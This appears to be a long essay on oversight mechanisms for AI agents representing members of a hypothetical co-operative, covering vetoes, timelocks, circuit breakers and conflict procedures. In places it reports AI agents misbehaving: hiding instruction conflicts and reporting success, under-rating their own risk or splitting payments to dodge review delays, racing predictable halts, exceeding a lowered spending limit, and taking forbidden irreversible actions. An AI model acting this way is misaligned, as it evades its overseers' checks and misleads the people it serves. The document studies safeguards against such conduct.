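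Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly had lodged 56 petitions of concern by March 2013, according to an official briefing in the Assembly's *Petitions of Concern* (2013). Use then rose sharply. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* analyses the Assembly's published data for the 2011–2016 term. Such totals overstate the number of separate disputes, because members can petition against each amendment to a bill. Two bills account for almost half of the petitions against legislation in the Assembly's *additional info on petitions of concern* (2013).

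Critics of the Northern Ireland Assembly's petition of concern had good grounds for complaint. The political scientist Jon Tonge told a parliamentary committee that members clearly used the petition as a veto between 2011 and 2016, and that the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) often did so alone (Hansard, *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2021). *Judicialising the legislative process* (Deb, 2021) recounts that members used petitions to block same-sex marriage and to stop the Assembly censuring ministers. The 1998 peace agreement had intended a special committee to check contested measures against human-rights and equality standards, but the Assembly never implemented this as planned, according to the Committee on the Administration of Justice (CAJ), a human-rights group (*Implementing the ‘Petition of Concern’*, 2018).

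The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* tightened the rules for petitions of concern. The 30 signatories can no longer all come from one party, and 30 members must confirm the petition after a 14-day wait. Members cannot petition against disciplinary sanctions or the first vote on a bill's general principles.

It is hard to credit the reform with the drop in petitions, because members had already lodged none between January 2020 and January 2022, before it took effect, according to a government statement published by the UK Parliament (2022). The DUP had also lost its ability to lodge a petition alone. It held 38 seats when it blocked same-sex marriage in November 2015, but it has held fewer than the required 30 since the 2017 election. The Assembly also did not sit for several of the years that followed.

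Unionist parties began using the petition again in January 2026, when they defeated a non-binding motion on observer status in the European Parliament with the first successful petition since 2015, as agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* reports. The parties had agreed in 2020 to exclude motions with no legal effect, but the Assembly had not yet written the necessary procedural rules. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of proceedings 27 May 2026* (2026), a committee was still drafting them in May and wanted giving reasons for a petition to be voluntary.

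In April, a bill to require a workforce plan for Irish-language schools passed its first main vote by 48 to 34, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026). The DUP petitioned against the bill in November. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that it fell on 24 November, although 43 of the 73 members present supported it.

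The DUP's leader had linked the petition to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in an unrelated dispute over a parade, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026). The bill's sponsor called the petition an abuse of a mechanism meant to protect minorities, and the DUP replied that it had used a lawful procedure. Both may be right, because the rule required a second party and a second signature but not a connection between the objection and the harm.

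Tonge's remedy, also in Hansard, was to limit how many petitions each party could lodge. A limit would make agents save their vetoes for what matters most. But a chair could get the prayer group to use up its vetoes on a few provocative proposals before raising the sale. CAJ, the same human-rights group, also warned in its *Written evidence on the Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern)* that closing one veto may push parties towards others.

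### Belgium's alarm bell

Belgium gives its language groups a weaker power. Under Article 54 of the constitution, three-quarters of the Dutch-speaking or French-speaking members of a parliamentary chamber can declare that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities. The chamber suspends the bill, and the cabinet has 30 days to recommend what to do. The chamber then votes. A group can do this only once per bill, and the procedure does not cover budgets or laws that already need a special majority.

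This "alarm bell" delays a bill without blocking it, as the legal scholar Alex Schwartz said at a seminar described in Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026). It also moves the dispute to the cabinet, where the constitution requires equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers, with the possible exception of the prime minister, so neither group can simply outvote the other.

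In the co-operative, the three could use the alarm bell to suspend the sale while two members from each side looked for another way to raise the money. They could not use it to keep an old ban in place for ever. But five determined members could still sell the room a month later, so the alarm bell suits the weekly schedule better than the sale.

### Who counts as a minority

Fixed labels make a group veto easy to apply, but they put people who fit neither label at a disadvantage. Suppose one of the five people in the events group instead wants the room as a quiet study, leaving four for events and three for prayer. Under simple majority, which takes five of the eight votes, her vote decides the result in 27% of the possible combinations of the other seven votes. If a decision also needs a majority within each group, it needs at least three votes from the events group and two from the prayer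 group. Those five votes are already a simple majority, so her vote can never change the result.

Schwartz found a milder version of this in Northern Ireland, using a similar calculation that treats each party as a bloc. Cross-community voting reduced the voting power of the Alliance Party, whose members register as neither unionist nor nationalist, by about 41 percentage points, and only the DUP gained voting power.

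Majority and minority labels also go out of date. Unionists were long the majority in Northern Ireland, but *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority* (Emerson, 2026) describes a change in how they see themselves. In the dispute over Irish-language schools, both sides could claim to be the minority that needs protection.

According to Slugger O'Toole, a group in Bosnia that claims a threat to its "vital interest" must first go through conciliation and then show the Constitutional Court that the measure really impairs that interest. Schwartz would presume that petitions about subjects such as language and flags are legitimate, but let the other side rebut this by showing that the measure does no appreciable harm. He thinks the petition against the Irish-language bill might fail this test.

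The co-operative could avoid labelling members by giving a veto to any three who show that a decision would do them serious and lasting harm. Losing the only place to pray would probably meet that test, unlike disliking the colour of the noticeboard. The member who wants a quiet study could join with any two others who shared her objection. It would be difficult, though, to find a judge of harm whom both sides trust.

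### Whether an agent may use the veto itself

If a buyer's offer expires at three in the morning, an agent that has to wake its member for permission to object may be too late, so requiring permission favours the sale. Even if the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that its member would object, it should object if losing the room would be more than nine times as bad for her as a needless delay.

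But an agent can object with little effort and, unlike a neighbour who blocks everything, doesn't have to face the others afterwards. Its instructions may also lead it to treat a mild preference about timing as a matter of principle. A veto that agents can use freely would probably become routine, as the petition of concern did while one party could use it alone.

The co-operative could let an agent lodge a temporary objection to an irreversible decision and require its principal to confirm the objection within a few days, much as members in Northern Ireland must now confirm a petition. The message to the principal should state the decision, the harm the agent expects and what happens if she does not reply. If she is in hospital, someone she has named in advance could answer for her.

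Withdrawing an objection needs stricter control than making one. The five could offer the prayer agents every Friday for a year in return for dropping their veto on the sale. An agent trying to win as many evenings as possible might accept, even though the sale would make those evenings impossible. Only the three members themselves should be able to give up their veto.

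## Cooling-off periods and delayed execution

A cooling-off period is a fixed wait between approval and execution, during which someone can cancel the decision. Without this wait, the agents could approve the sale of the common room at two in the morning and sign the contract a second later, and the three members who pray there would have no chance to use their veto. A timelock is a cooling-off period that software enforces.

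Suppose the co-operative sets a seven-day wait for the sale. Once the agents approve the sale, the software queues the contract and sends every member a notice stating the price, the buyer's name, when the sale will go through and how to stop it. Members can review the contract during that week. If someone with the authority to cancel the sale does so, the software removes it from the queue. Otherwise, the software signs the contract when the week ends.

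The queue should contain the contract itself, not a summary. If the orchestrator could change the price on the sixth day, members would have spent most of the week reviewing a different deal, so any change should restart the clock. The software should also check, just before signing, that the agent still has permission to sell, because a longer wait leaves more time for that permission to change. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that negotiates for several days with a $20,000 limit. Its principal lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through, but the agent checked only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit.

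### Four ways to gain time

| Mechanism | What starts it | What happens in the meantime | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Approval of any decision of a listed kind | The decision has no effect yet | It also holds up harmless and urgent decisions |
| Risk-triggered delay | A high risk score or a member's objection | Other decisions go ahead | A harmful decision with a low score goes through at once |
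| Circuit breaker | A threshold, such as too many payments in an hour | All activity of that kind stops | It leaves earlier damage in place |
| Rollback window | Execution of the decision | The decision has taken effect, but someone can still reverse it | Others may be unable or unwilling to return what they received |

In Belgium's alarm bell procedure, an objection starts the delay. A rollback window protects the members less than a wait before execution does. Even if the contract lets them cancel the sale within a week, the buyer may have knocked down a wall before they do.

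### How long the wait has to be

A cooling-off period can prevent a harmful decision only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel < length of the wait,

and only if someone who objects has the power to cancel. Suppose members learn about decisions from a weekly summary, need two days to talk and need another day to reach the person who can cancel. In the worst case this takes ten days, so a seven-day wait could end before they act. If the software notified them directly and they read the message within a day, they would need only four days. Better notice can therefore replace some of the waiting.

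Who can cancel matters at least as much as how long the wait is. Suppose each of the three prayer members has a 60% chance of seeing the notice and responding in time, independently of the others. If any one of them can cancel, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three have to agree, the chance falls to 0.6³, or about 22%. If only the chair can cancel and she supports the sale, a longer wait doesn't help.

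Letting any member cancel would give every member a veto. A compromise would let one member extend the wait by a week, once per decision, while cancelling the sale would still take three members. The first member to see the notice could then gain time for the other two needed to cancel.

A delay can also help people who cannot cancel a change, if they can leave before it takes effect. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) examines rollups, systems that process transactions away from a main blockchain and record the results on it. It recommends at least 30 days' notice of any non-emergency change that affects withdrawals or the checking of transactions, so that users can take their money out under the old rules. Instant upgrades, which gave users no time to leave, were common. In the co-operative, a member might use such a period to withdraw her savings, but leaving would still mean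 losing the use of the common room.

### Queues and chains of decisions

Waiting creates a backlog. The average number of pending decisions is

decisions per day × days that each one waits.

If a group of agents makes 200 decisions a day and holds each for 24 hours before carrying it out, 200 are pending at any time. A three-day hold would raise this to 600. If the group holds only the riskiest 5% for 24 hours, 10 are pending. If each review takes three minutes, people can review a day's held decisions in half an hour instead of ten hours, and they are more likely to do it properly.

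The smaller queue catches harmful decisions only if the risk score ranks them high. Suppose two of the 200 daily decisions would do serious harm, and the score puts nine in ten such decisions among the riskiest 5%. Over 30 days, six of the 60 harmful decisions would still go through with no wait. An agent that rates its own decisions also has a reason to rate them low if a delay would stop it finishing its task. It might also split a £10,000 payment into twenty payments of £500, so the software should check totals as well as single payments.

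Waits add up when each step depends on the one before. To sell the room, the agents might need to get a valuation, hire a lawyer, advertise, choose a buyer and sign a contract. A 24-hour wait after each step adds five days to the sale. If only the contract has to wait, the sale takes one extra day. Steps that run side by side add only the longest of their waits.

Holding a small share of decisions can slow long chains of them. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a 24-hour hold, the average added delay is 12 hours, but about 40% of chains face at least one hold (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This would make it hard to predict when a result will arrive.

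### Timelocks in blockchain organisations

There is more practical experience with software-enforced waits in blockchain organisations than in AI agent systems. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members typically vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, and software can carry out the result. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of nine established DAOs, chosen for variety and good records. The comparison therefore shows how the safeguards work but not how often they succeed.

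A timelock gives developers and members time to check that the queued instruction matches the proposal they approved and to look for errors or malicious code. But Madhwal and colleagues point out that a timelock cannot stop an unsafe action by itself. Someone has to notice the problem and have the power to act before the wait ends.

Some DAOs give the power to cancel a delayed decision to a guardian or a security council, often a committice in which several members must sign. Others could cancel by a second vote, but a three-day vote would end after a two-day timelock had expired. The second vote may also be decided by the same few large voters who approved the decision. A guardian can act faster, but one who can cancel anything has a veto over the whole organisation. The co-operative could reduce this risk by letting its guardian cancel only listed kinds of decision, requiring her to publish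 a reason, and letting members replace her.

Members also need to know who can change the wait. *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026) separates three settings: a delay before the count that gives people time to take part, a limit on how long voting lasts, and a timelock after approval that lets users prepare. An automated role with few other powers queues and executes successful proposals. Stakeholders can change all three settings by vote. If the co-operative copied this rule, the five could cut the wait to zero on Monday and sell the room on Tuesday. To prevent that, a vote to shorten the wait should take effect only after the existing wait has passed.

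### How Beanstalk's waiting period failed

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a digital token intended to keep a steady value. Its procedure for emergency changes required a 24-hour wait and about two-thirds of the voting power, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025). On 17 April 2022, after the 24 hours had passed, an attacker briefly borrowed about $1 billion, used it to gain the necessary votes and immediately carried out a malicious proposal.

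*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts the damage from the Beanstalk attack at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at around $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the project's developers, reports that about $77 million of users' assets were stolen. The developers shut off voting and paused the system only after the theft. By then, recovering the money depended on the attacker's consent, and Fortune (2022) reported that the developers offered to let the attacker keep 10% in exchange for returning the rest.

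The wait failed because it came before the decisive votes, not after them. Anyone who looked at the proposal during those 24 hours would have seen that it did not yet have enough support to pass. Once it did, nobody had time to cancel it. The co-operative would have the same weakness if it announced a possible sale a week ahead but signed the contract as soon as the vote passed.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* identifies another missing delay, between acquiring votes and being able to use them. If only votes held before the proposal appeared had counted, votes bought or borrowed at the last minute would have been useless. Under this rule, someone who joined the co-operative during the notice period could not vote on the sale. The co-operative would need both this rule and a wait after approval, since five longstanding members can also make a harmful decision.

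### Emergency routes around the wait

A 30-day wait gives little protection if the same people can declare an emergency and finish the sale in an hour. An emergency power is safer if it can only stop actions. For example, the chair could freeze the sale at once but would still need the normal vote and wait to complete it.

Aave, a blockchain lending service, worked roughly this way in November 2023. According to Madhwal and colleagues, it paused the affected markets after someone identified a vulnerability, then handled the recovery through ordinary governance. This is one successful case, which they use only as an illustration.

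*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) provides broader evidence from 705 attacks and similar incidents. The time needed to contain an incident varied with who could trigger the response: a fixed set of key holders, a delegated committee or a full vote. Narrow measures, such as freezing one account or feature, contained incidents at least as well as measures that covered a whole service or network, and were slightly faster at the median. The data are observational, so narrow measures may have looked good partly because people used them on easier problems. Still, the results suggest that the co-operative could freeze the sale without freezing the Friday schedule.

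Emergency powers are common even in systems advertised as having rules nobody can change. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks that found 16 with active functions for freezing funds and another 19 that could add them with fairly small changes. Such powers tend to outlast the emergency. Elem and Talmon compare them to Israel's state of emergency, which successive governments have renewed since 1948. Emergency powers in the co-operative should therefore expire after a few days unless the members renew them, and each renewal should require more votes than the last.

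The power to stop actions is sometimes not enough. If a pause cannot contain a software fault, someone may have to install a repair before the normal waiting period ends. The co-operative could allow this for repairs that restore the previous version, while keeping the full waiting period for new features and any transfer of property.

### Delays among many agents

Reid and colleagues propose waiting periods for markets in which agents from many organisations deal with one another. In their example, one seller cuts its price slightly and many shopping agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and all the agents move to the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price too. Each agent is doing what its principal wants, but together they make the market unstable.

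One remedy is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which gives sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond. Reid and colleagues expect the delay to dampen the cycle, but that probably depends on how the market applies it. If 1,000 agents decide to switch at noon and each has to wait exactly one hour, they will all switch at one o'clock. Random waits of up to ten hours would spread them out to about 100 an hour. The agents would also need to check the price again before buying, or they would act on old information.

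For individual deals, Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period in which principals can step in before a transaction becomes final. Both agents would also write out the terms in a fixed format before committing, so that a principal could see, for example, that one agent's terms include delivery in the price and the other's do not.

The circuit breakers work in tiers. As activity passes each threshold, a platform first limits how fast agents can act and eventually pauses everything. Organisations can set similar limits on each of their own agents, such as a maximum number of actions per hour or a total spending cap. The hard part is choosing thresholds that stop runaway agents without interrupting agents that are just busy.

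These are still proposals, and they depend on someone running the market. Reid and colleagues note that no operator can currently halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. Nobody has brought the operators together to agree on a procedure, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped everyone's business.

### Whether a coming halt makes traders rush

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, and researchers have long worried that these trading halts might cause the panic they are meant to stop. If a 7% fall will halt the market, traders may hurry to sell at 6%. Economists call this the magnet effect. According to *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018), its signs are heavier trading and larger price swings close to the limit.

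*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews mixed evidence on whether price limits, which forbid trades beyond a set price, draw prices toward the limit. Studies found this "magnet effect" in Korea and in a sample of 439 Taiwanese stocks, but a study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to move back from the limit.

In March 2020, US exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four occasions. WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The holding back is evidence against a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that price falls in the same events seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. WFE represents the organisations that run the halts, but it used detailed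 trading data, while the Golub Center's observation was informal. Prices can also fall faster near a threshold because the news is bad, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison designed to isolate the effect of trading halts. Just after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that, on balance, the halts helped to stabilise the market.

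AI agents might behave differently from these traders. An agent told to finish its purchases today has a clear reason to hurry if it can predict a pause. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds on shared resources so that agents cannot game them. Secrecy makes rushing harder, but it also stops members from checking whether the operator applied the rule fairly. The operator could publish the threshold after each halt and then change it.

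A softer limit may work as well as a full stop. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found in a simulation that price limits prevented price falls about as well as circuit breakers, which halt trading, when both used the same price range and time period. The simulated falls came from mistaken orders, so the result may not hold for falls with other causes. The co-operative's nearest equivalent would be to cap an agent's spending at £50 an hour instead of freezing its account, so that it could still buy light bulbs.

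### When waiting does harm

In September 2021, voters at Compound, another blockchain lending service, approved an upgrade with a fault that sent out tokens by mistake. Madhwal and colleagues explain that the repair had to go through the same slow governance process, and that a power to pause could not necessarily recover tokens already sent. A waiting period gives people a chance to find such a fault before an upgrade takes effect, but it can also let losses grow by delaying the repair.

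Some decisions also lose their value if they are delayed. If the agents approve the schedule on Thursday and the software holds it for 48 hours, the prayer group misses its Friday evening. A member of the events group who can extend any wait could deliberately cause such a delay each time the agents give the evening to the prayer group. The weekly schedule should take effect at once, or the agents should approve it early enough for the wait to end before Friday.

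A simple calculation shows which decisions are worth holding. Let p be the chance that a decision is harmful, r the chance that someone catches the harm during the wait, L the loss that nobody could recover afterwards and c the cost of waiting. The wait is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c.

For the sale, suppose p is 2%, r is 80% and L is £200,000. The wait is then worth £3,200 on average, so the members should accept it if it costs £500 in extra fees. For a box of light bulbs with the same chances and £5 in return postage, the wait is worth £0.08. A wait nobody uses is worthless, because r is then zero. The calculation leaves out what the room means to the three, so the members should agree in advance on a list of decisions that always wait.

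Losses from blockchain attacks support concentrating delays on a few decisions. Elem and Talmon found that rare catastrophes caused much of the total loss. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of such losses, their exponent of 1.33 would mean that the largest 1% of incidents caused about a third of the damage. These cases are hard to recognise in advance, so a list of irreversible actions is safer than a risk score alone.

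Software can block a harm without a waiting period if the harm is easy to define. Elem and Talmon describe a system that rejects any blockchain transaction that would break fixed rules. The co-operative could have its software refuse to transfer the room unless seven members had approved the sale. Such checks take almost no time, but they cannot catch a harm that nobody thought to write a rule about.

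Irreversible steps are also easy to overlook. Once an agent has sent members' financial details to a buyer, cancelling the sale will not undo the disclosure. Small steps can together make a decision hard to reverse before the agents take the final one. By the time the contract enters the queue, they may have hired an estate agent, moved the prayer mats into storage and promised the money to a builder. The wait should therefore begin before the first step that would be hard to undo, even if this makes the sale take longer.

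## Procedures for settling conflicts between agents

A cooling-off period gives the three praying members time to object to the sale of the common room, but someone still has to decide whether to uphold their objection. A conflict procedure must specify how conflicts are detected and classified, what stops in the meantime, who decides and on what record, and how the losing side can appeal. Without such a procedure, whoever acts first tends to win, because an objection has little effect once another agent has signed the contract.

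### Noticing that there is a conflict

Software can catch some conflicts by comparing requests, for example when two agents book the same evening, but relying on the agents to report the rest would be unwise. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tests what agents do when two sources of equal rank, their stored memory and a written procedure, give them incompatible instructions. The test covers 52 scenarios and 1,383 runs on three open-weight models. In 89% of the runs, the agent chose one source without telling anyone about the conflict. Agents followed the written procedure between 28% and 97% of the time, and the order of the two instructions affected the result.

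A member's agent may have a record that she wants Fridays kept for prayer, but use a booking procedure that fills every free evening with events. It might then book a film on a Friday and report success. Software outside the agents should therefore check their requests against one another and against the blind first votes.

### Four kinds of conflict

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) traces most conflicts between agents to clashing goals, shared resources, partial information, divided authority and bad timing. When choosing a procedure, it is more useful to ask what could settle the dispute than what caused it.

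| Kind | Example | What can settle it | What to freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many people the fire rules allow in the room | Evidence, such as the certificate | Decisions that depend on the number |
| Resources | Two groups book the same evening | A turn-taking rule or a bargain | Both bookings |
| Authority | The chair and the treasurer give an agent opposite orders | A written record of who may decide what | The disputed orders |
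| Values | Whether the room should serve the most people or those with nowhere else to go | A decision that both sides accept as legitimate | Anything hard to undo |

The label given to a conflict can decide the outcome. If the orchestrator treats the sale as a dispute over resources, it will probably compare the price with what the three would pay to keep the room, and they may not have much money. An objector should be able to challenge the label. Until someone rules on the challenge, the software should apply whichever label's freeze is stricter.

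A dispute over values may never end in agreement, and Leibo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress* that it doesn't have to. They compare society to a patchwork quilt of communities with different norms, stitched together by courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. In their account, people can follow shared rules while still disagreeing with them. The co-operative's eight agents therefore don't need to agree on what the room is for.

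This is a good argument against pushing agents towards consensus, but a weaker defence of any particular convention. A rule that gives every Friday to events could also keep the peace for years if the three had nowhere else to go. The argument also leaves open whether agents should bargain or follow fixed rules, since the conventions it covers include both courts and negotiation.

### The case for letting agents negotiate

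The best reason to negotiate is that the parties know things the people who wrote the rules did not. If the prayer group needs only the hour after sunset and the film can start at eight, both can have Friday. A rule that awards whole evenings would give Friday to only one of them.

Poudel and colleagues tested negotiation on a simulated power network. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared control of diesel generators and batteries. One tried to cut costs, and the other to keep fuel and charge in reserve. The researchers compared direct bargaining, a mediator agent that proposed compromises, and a fixed formula that averaged the agents' demands. In one randomly chosen trial of each method, bargaining produced agreement in 5 rounds and mediation in 9. The formula produced no agreement within the 10-round limit, so the software imposed the formula's last average.

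Over 20 trials, however, the three methods gave similar results on average. Both agents also ran on the same model, and they argued about megawatts, which are easier to divide than a place of worship.

The formula has a flaw that matters for minorities. It gives each agent's demand a weight of

(distance from the last average to its opening demand) / (distance from the last average to its current demand),

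which is meant to reward compromise. Suppose the dispute is over ten Fridays, and the prayer side opens by asking for six while the events side offers none. The average is three. If the prayer side then comes down to five and the events side goes up to two, their weights are 1.5 and 3, and the new average is (1.5 × 5 + 3 × 2) / 4.5, which is still three. When the dispute is over a single number, concessions never move the result unless someone crosses the average. The three would have done better to open by asking for all ten. With several quantities in dispute, as on the power network, concessions can shift the result.

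*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) describes a case where a fixed rule works badly. Two robots prefer the same goal. A rule that favours the lower-numbered robot leaves the other with a long trip, and the job takes 8 steps. When each robot's model judged the case separately, both assigned the goal to the higher-numbered robot, and the job took 5 steps. But the robots exchanged no messages, and a rule that minimised the longest trip would have made the same assignment. The example is therefore stronger evidence against a poorly chosen rule than for negotiation.

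The outcome of bargaining also depends on what happens if talks fail. If the fallback is a majority vote, the five lose nothing by refusing every offer. If the fallback is the turn-taking ledger, the three can expect three Fridays in eight and have no reason to accept less. A minority should therefore care more about the fallback than about how well its agent argues.

But the agent's skill still matters. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites experiments in which people exploited language models through persistence and adversarial prompts, and models conceded where a person would have held out. The paper proposes a confidential model that mediates between two parties and suggests a deal, which binds them only if both accept. The prayer group could tell such a model that one hour would be enough without revealing this to the other side.

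AI can also help people negotiate without deciding the outcome for them. In two studies described in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), a system prepared people for mediation of a conflict between roommates and wrote a report for the human mediator. Participants rated their preparation roughly as highly as people prepared by professional mediators rated theirs. These short-term ratings don't show that the settlements were better, but the setting is similar to a quarrel over a common room.

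### The case for declaring precedence in advance

The opposite approach is to rank the rules before any dispute arises and send whatever the ranking does not cover to a person. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture of this kind for controlling agents while they run. It rejects letting agents settle conflicts in natural language because nobody could audit the result. Under SARC, an auditor with the written rules and the log can check mechanically whether the system followed the rules, without access to the model or its prompts. With only a transcript of two agents bargaining, the auditor would have no rule to compare the outcome with.

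When several rules call for a human decision, SARC ranks regulatory rules first, then contractual rules, then operational ones. It breaks ties using an order declared at deployment. If an action needs the authority of several principals, all of them must have given it unless the designers have declared that any one is enough. An action that breaks any agent's hard constraint cannot go ahead, and if this leaves no permissible action, the case goes to a person.

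The audit objection is strong against agents that settle a conflict privately and act at once, but weaker against agents that only draft a settlement. Agents could write the terms into fixed fields, software could check those terms against the declared rules, and the members could approve or reject them. The auditor would then have specific terms to check, and the co-operative could still discover that the film can start at eight.

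The case against negotiation rests on argument rather than on Besanson's tests, which involved no disputes between agents. The tests simulated a purchasing task with 1,000 orders per run. SARC blocked every order that broke a hard rule, but so did two simpler systems.

A declared order of precedence also needs to be enforced outside the prompt. In the experiments on conflicting instructions, an explicit order of precedence made the stronger models more compliant, but never fully compliant. One model that had consistently refused to take forbidden, irreversible actions took them 90% of the time once its prompt contained a precedence rule.

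A minority is most at risk when none of its claims are on the list. If the house rules count as a contract, an evening that the prayer group has won under the ledger outranks the orchestrator's operational aim of filling the room. But a licence that obliges the co-operative to show films on Fridays is also a contract, so the result depends on how the designers chose to break ties. If the chair promised the three a Friday during Ramadan but nobody wrote it down, the promise has no rank.

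*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests settling conflicts with either priority rules for each type of task or a separate agent that only arbitrates. An arbitrating agent would be fast, and probably good enough for double bookings. But in a dispute over values, it would have to choose the weights that the members disagree about.

### When nobody with authority can be reached

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, give four rules for disputes inside companies over the packaged skills that agents use:

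- The owner named in the current record stays in charge until a named authority changes the record. The change must carry the authority's identity, the evidence it considered and the time.
- A disputed release stays on hold until the named authority confirms it. The authority needs evidence both that the skill does its job and that it runs within its technical limits.
- If the authority is unreachable, or the system that holds the governing data is down, the agents lose capability. Nobody else gains the power to approve.
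- Every escalation goes into the audit trail.

The rule about lost capability is the most useful for the co-operative. If its arbitrator is in hospital when a dispute over the sale arises, the agents can still order light bulbs but cannot sign the contract. A rule that passed the decision to the chair after 48 hours would give a chair who wanted the sale a reason to make the arbitrator hard to reach.

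However, losing a capability can favour one side. If the software falls back on last week's schedule and the dispute began in an events week, events would get every Friday until the arbitrator recovered. The co-operative should therefore choose the fallback for each capability separately. For Fridays, the ledger can keep assigning turns without a ruling. For urgent repairs, such as a leaking roof, a deputy named in advance would be better because the work can't wait for the arbitrator to recover.

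The ownership rule favours whoever wrote the record. If the record names the events group as the room's owner because that group set up the booking software, the three start every dispute at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no organisational study has examined how disputes escalate under their architecture, so the four rules are untested.

### Escalation as a software operation

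Sending a dispute to a person sounds simple, but an agent that has asked for help may carry on working. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines escalation as an operation that the software carries out:

1. It suspends the agent and saves its current state.
2. It registers a pending approval with a named authority and notifies that authority.
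3. It waits for an answer.
4. It resumes from the saved state and applies the answer.

Besides answering yes or no, the authority might change the terms, let the agent continue with fewer permissions, or undo earlier steps where feasible. Cancelling a surveyor's visit can be undone, but sending an email cannot, so Tallam requires explicit permission for irreversible actions.

Tallam's definition sets no deadline, but Besanson adds one in a purchasing example. The software holds any order of €50,000 or more, and a manager has ten minutes to approve, deny or change it. If the manager doesn't answer, the software denies the order. A changed order goes through all the checks again. Ten minutes may suit a purchase but would make no sense for the sale of a room, and any deadline works only if people can keep up with the requests.

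When an agent escalates a dispute over a contract, the system has to freeze the contract itself so that no agent can sign it. If only the prayer group's agent stops, for example, the other seven can keep negotiating with the buyer.

Resuming can also go wrong if the connection failed just as an agent was signing and nobody knows whether the signature went through. Liu and colleagues propose that the software look for a receipt before trying again. If it cannot tell what happened, it should hold the action until someone finds out, unless the receiving system is certain to discard duplicates.

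### Disputes between organisations

Inside the co-operative, the same house rules apply to everyone. But when its agents deal with a buyer's agents, each side may sincerely claim that its own agent acted correctly. The agents may even have used the same word differently, since "authorised" might mean that the members have voted, or only that the agent may discuss a price.

Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whose interpretation will count when agents share a platform or an agreement. The agreement should name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and give each side a period to cancel high-value commitments. The evidence would come from a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature stops the signer from later giving a different account, but it does not prove that the action happened.

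Reid and colleagues warn that these remedies work only at human speed. If an arbitrator needs three weeks to rule and the buyer's agent resells the room in three minutes, a third party will own the room by the time of the ruling. Arbitration therefore needs a ban on resale until the cancellation period ends. The open internet has no shared agreement to rely on, so the co-operative would have to write all of this into the contract and refuse buyers who won't sign.

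Some people affected by a dispute have no agent in it, such as neighbours from other buildings who may come to pray in the room without being members. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that people who bear the consequences of an agent's actions without having delegated anything to it need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. A first step here would be to post the arbitrator's phone number on the door.

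### The sale of the room, from objection to ruling

Suppose the house rules require seven of eight votes to sell the common room. A developer offers £200,000 for a 99-year lease on it. Five vote to accept and three vote against. The five say the rule does not apply because a lease is not a sale.

The software finds the lease on its list of actions that are hard to undo and puts the contract in the queue. One prayer agent objects, and its member confirms the objection the next day. If all three agents had conformed, nobody would have objected.

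The members disagree about what the roof repair will cost, whether a lease counts as a sale, and what the room is for. The arbitrator should first settle the question of authority, which is whether the lease counts as a sale. If it does, the vote has failed and the other two disputes can wait.

Meanwhile, the software blocks the signature, any transfer of members' details to the developer and any work on the room. The Friday schedule continues. Both sides chose the arbitrator before any dispute arose. She reads the full contract, the house rules, the first votes and the agents' messages. She also hears from the members directly, since an agent's summary may have left out what matters most to them. If she does not rule within 14 days, the lease does not go ahead.

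She rules that a 99-year lease takes the room away as surely as a sale would, so it needs seven votes. The five have a week to appeal to a panel of three people from outside the co-operative, and the freeze stays in place until the panel has finished.

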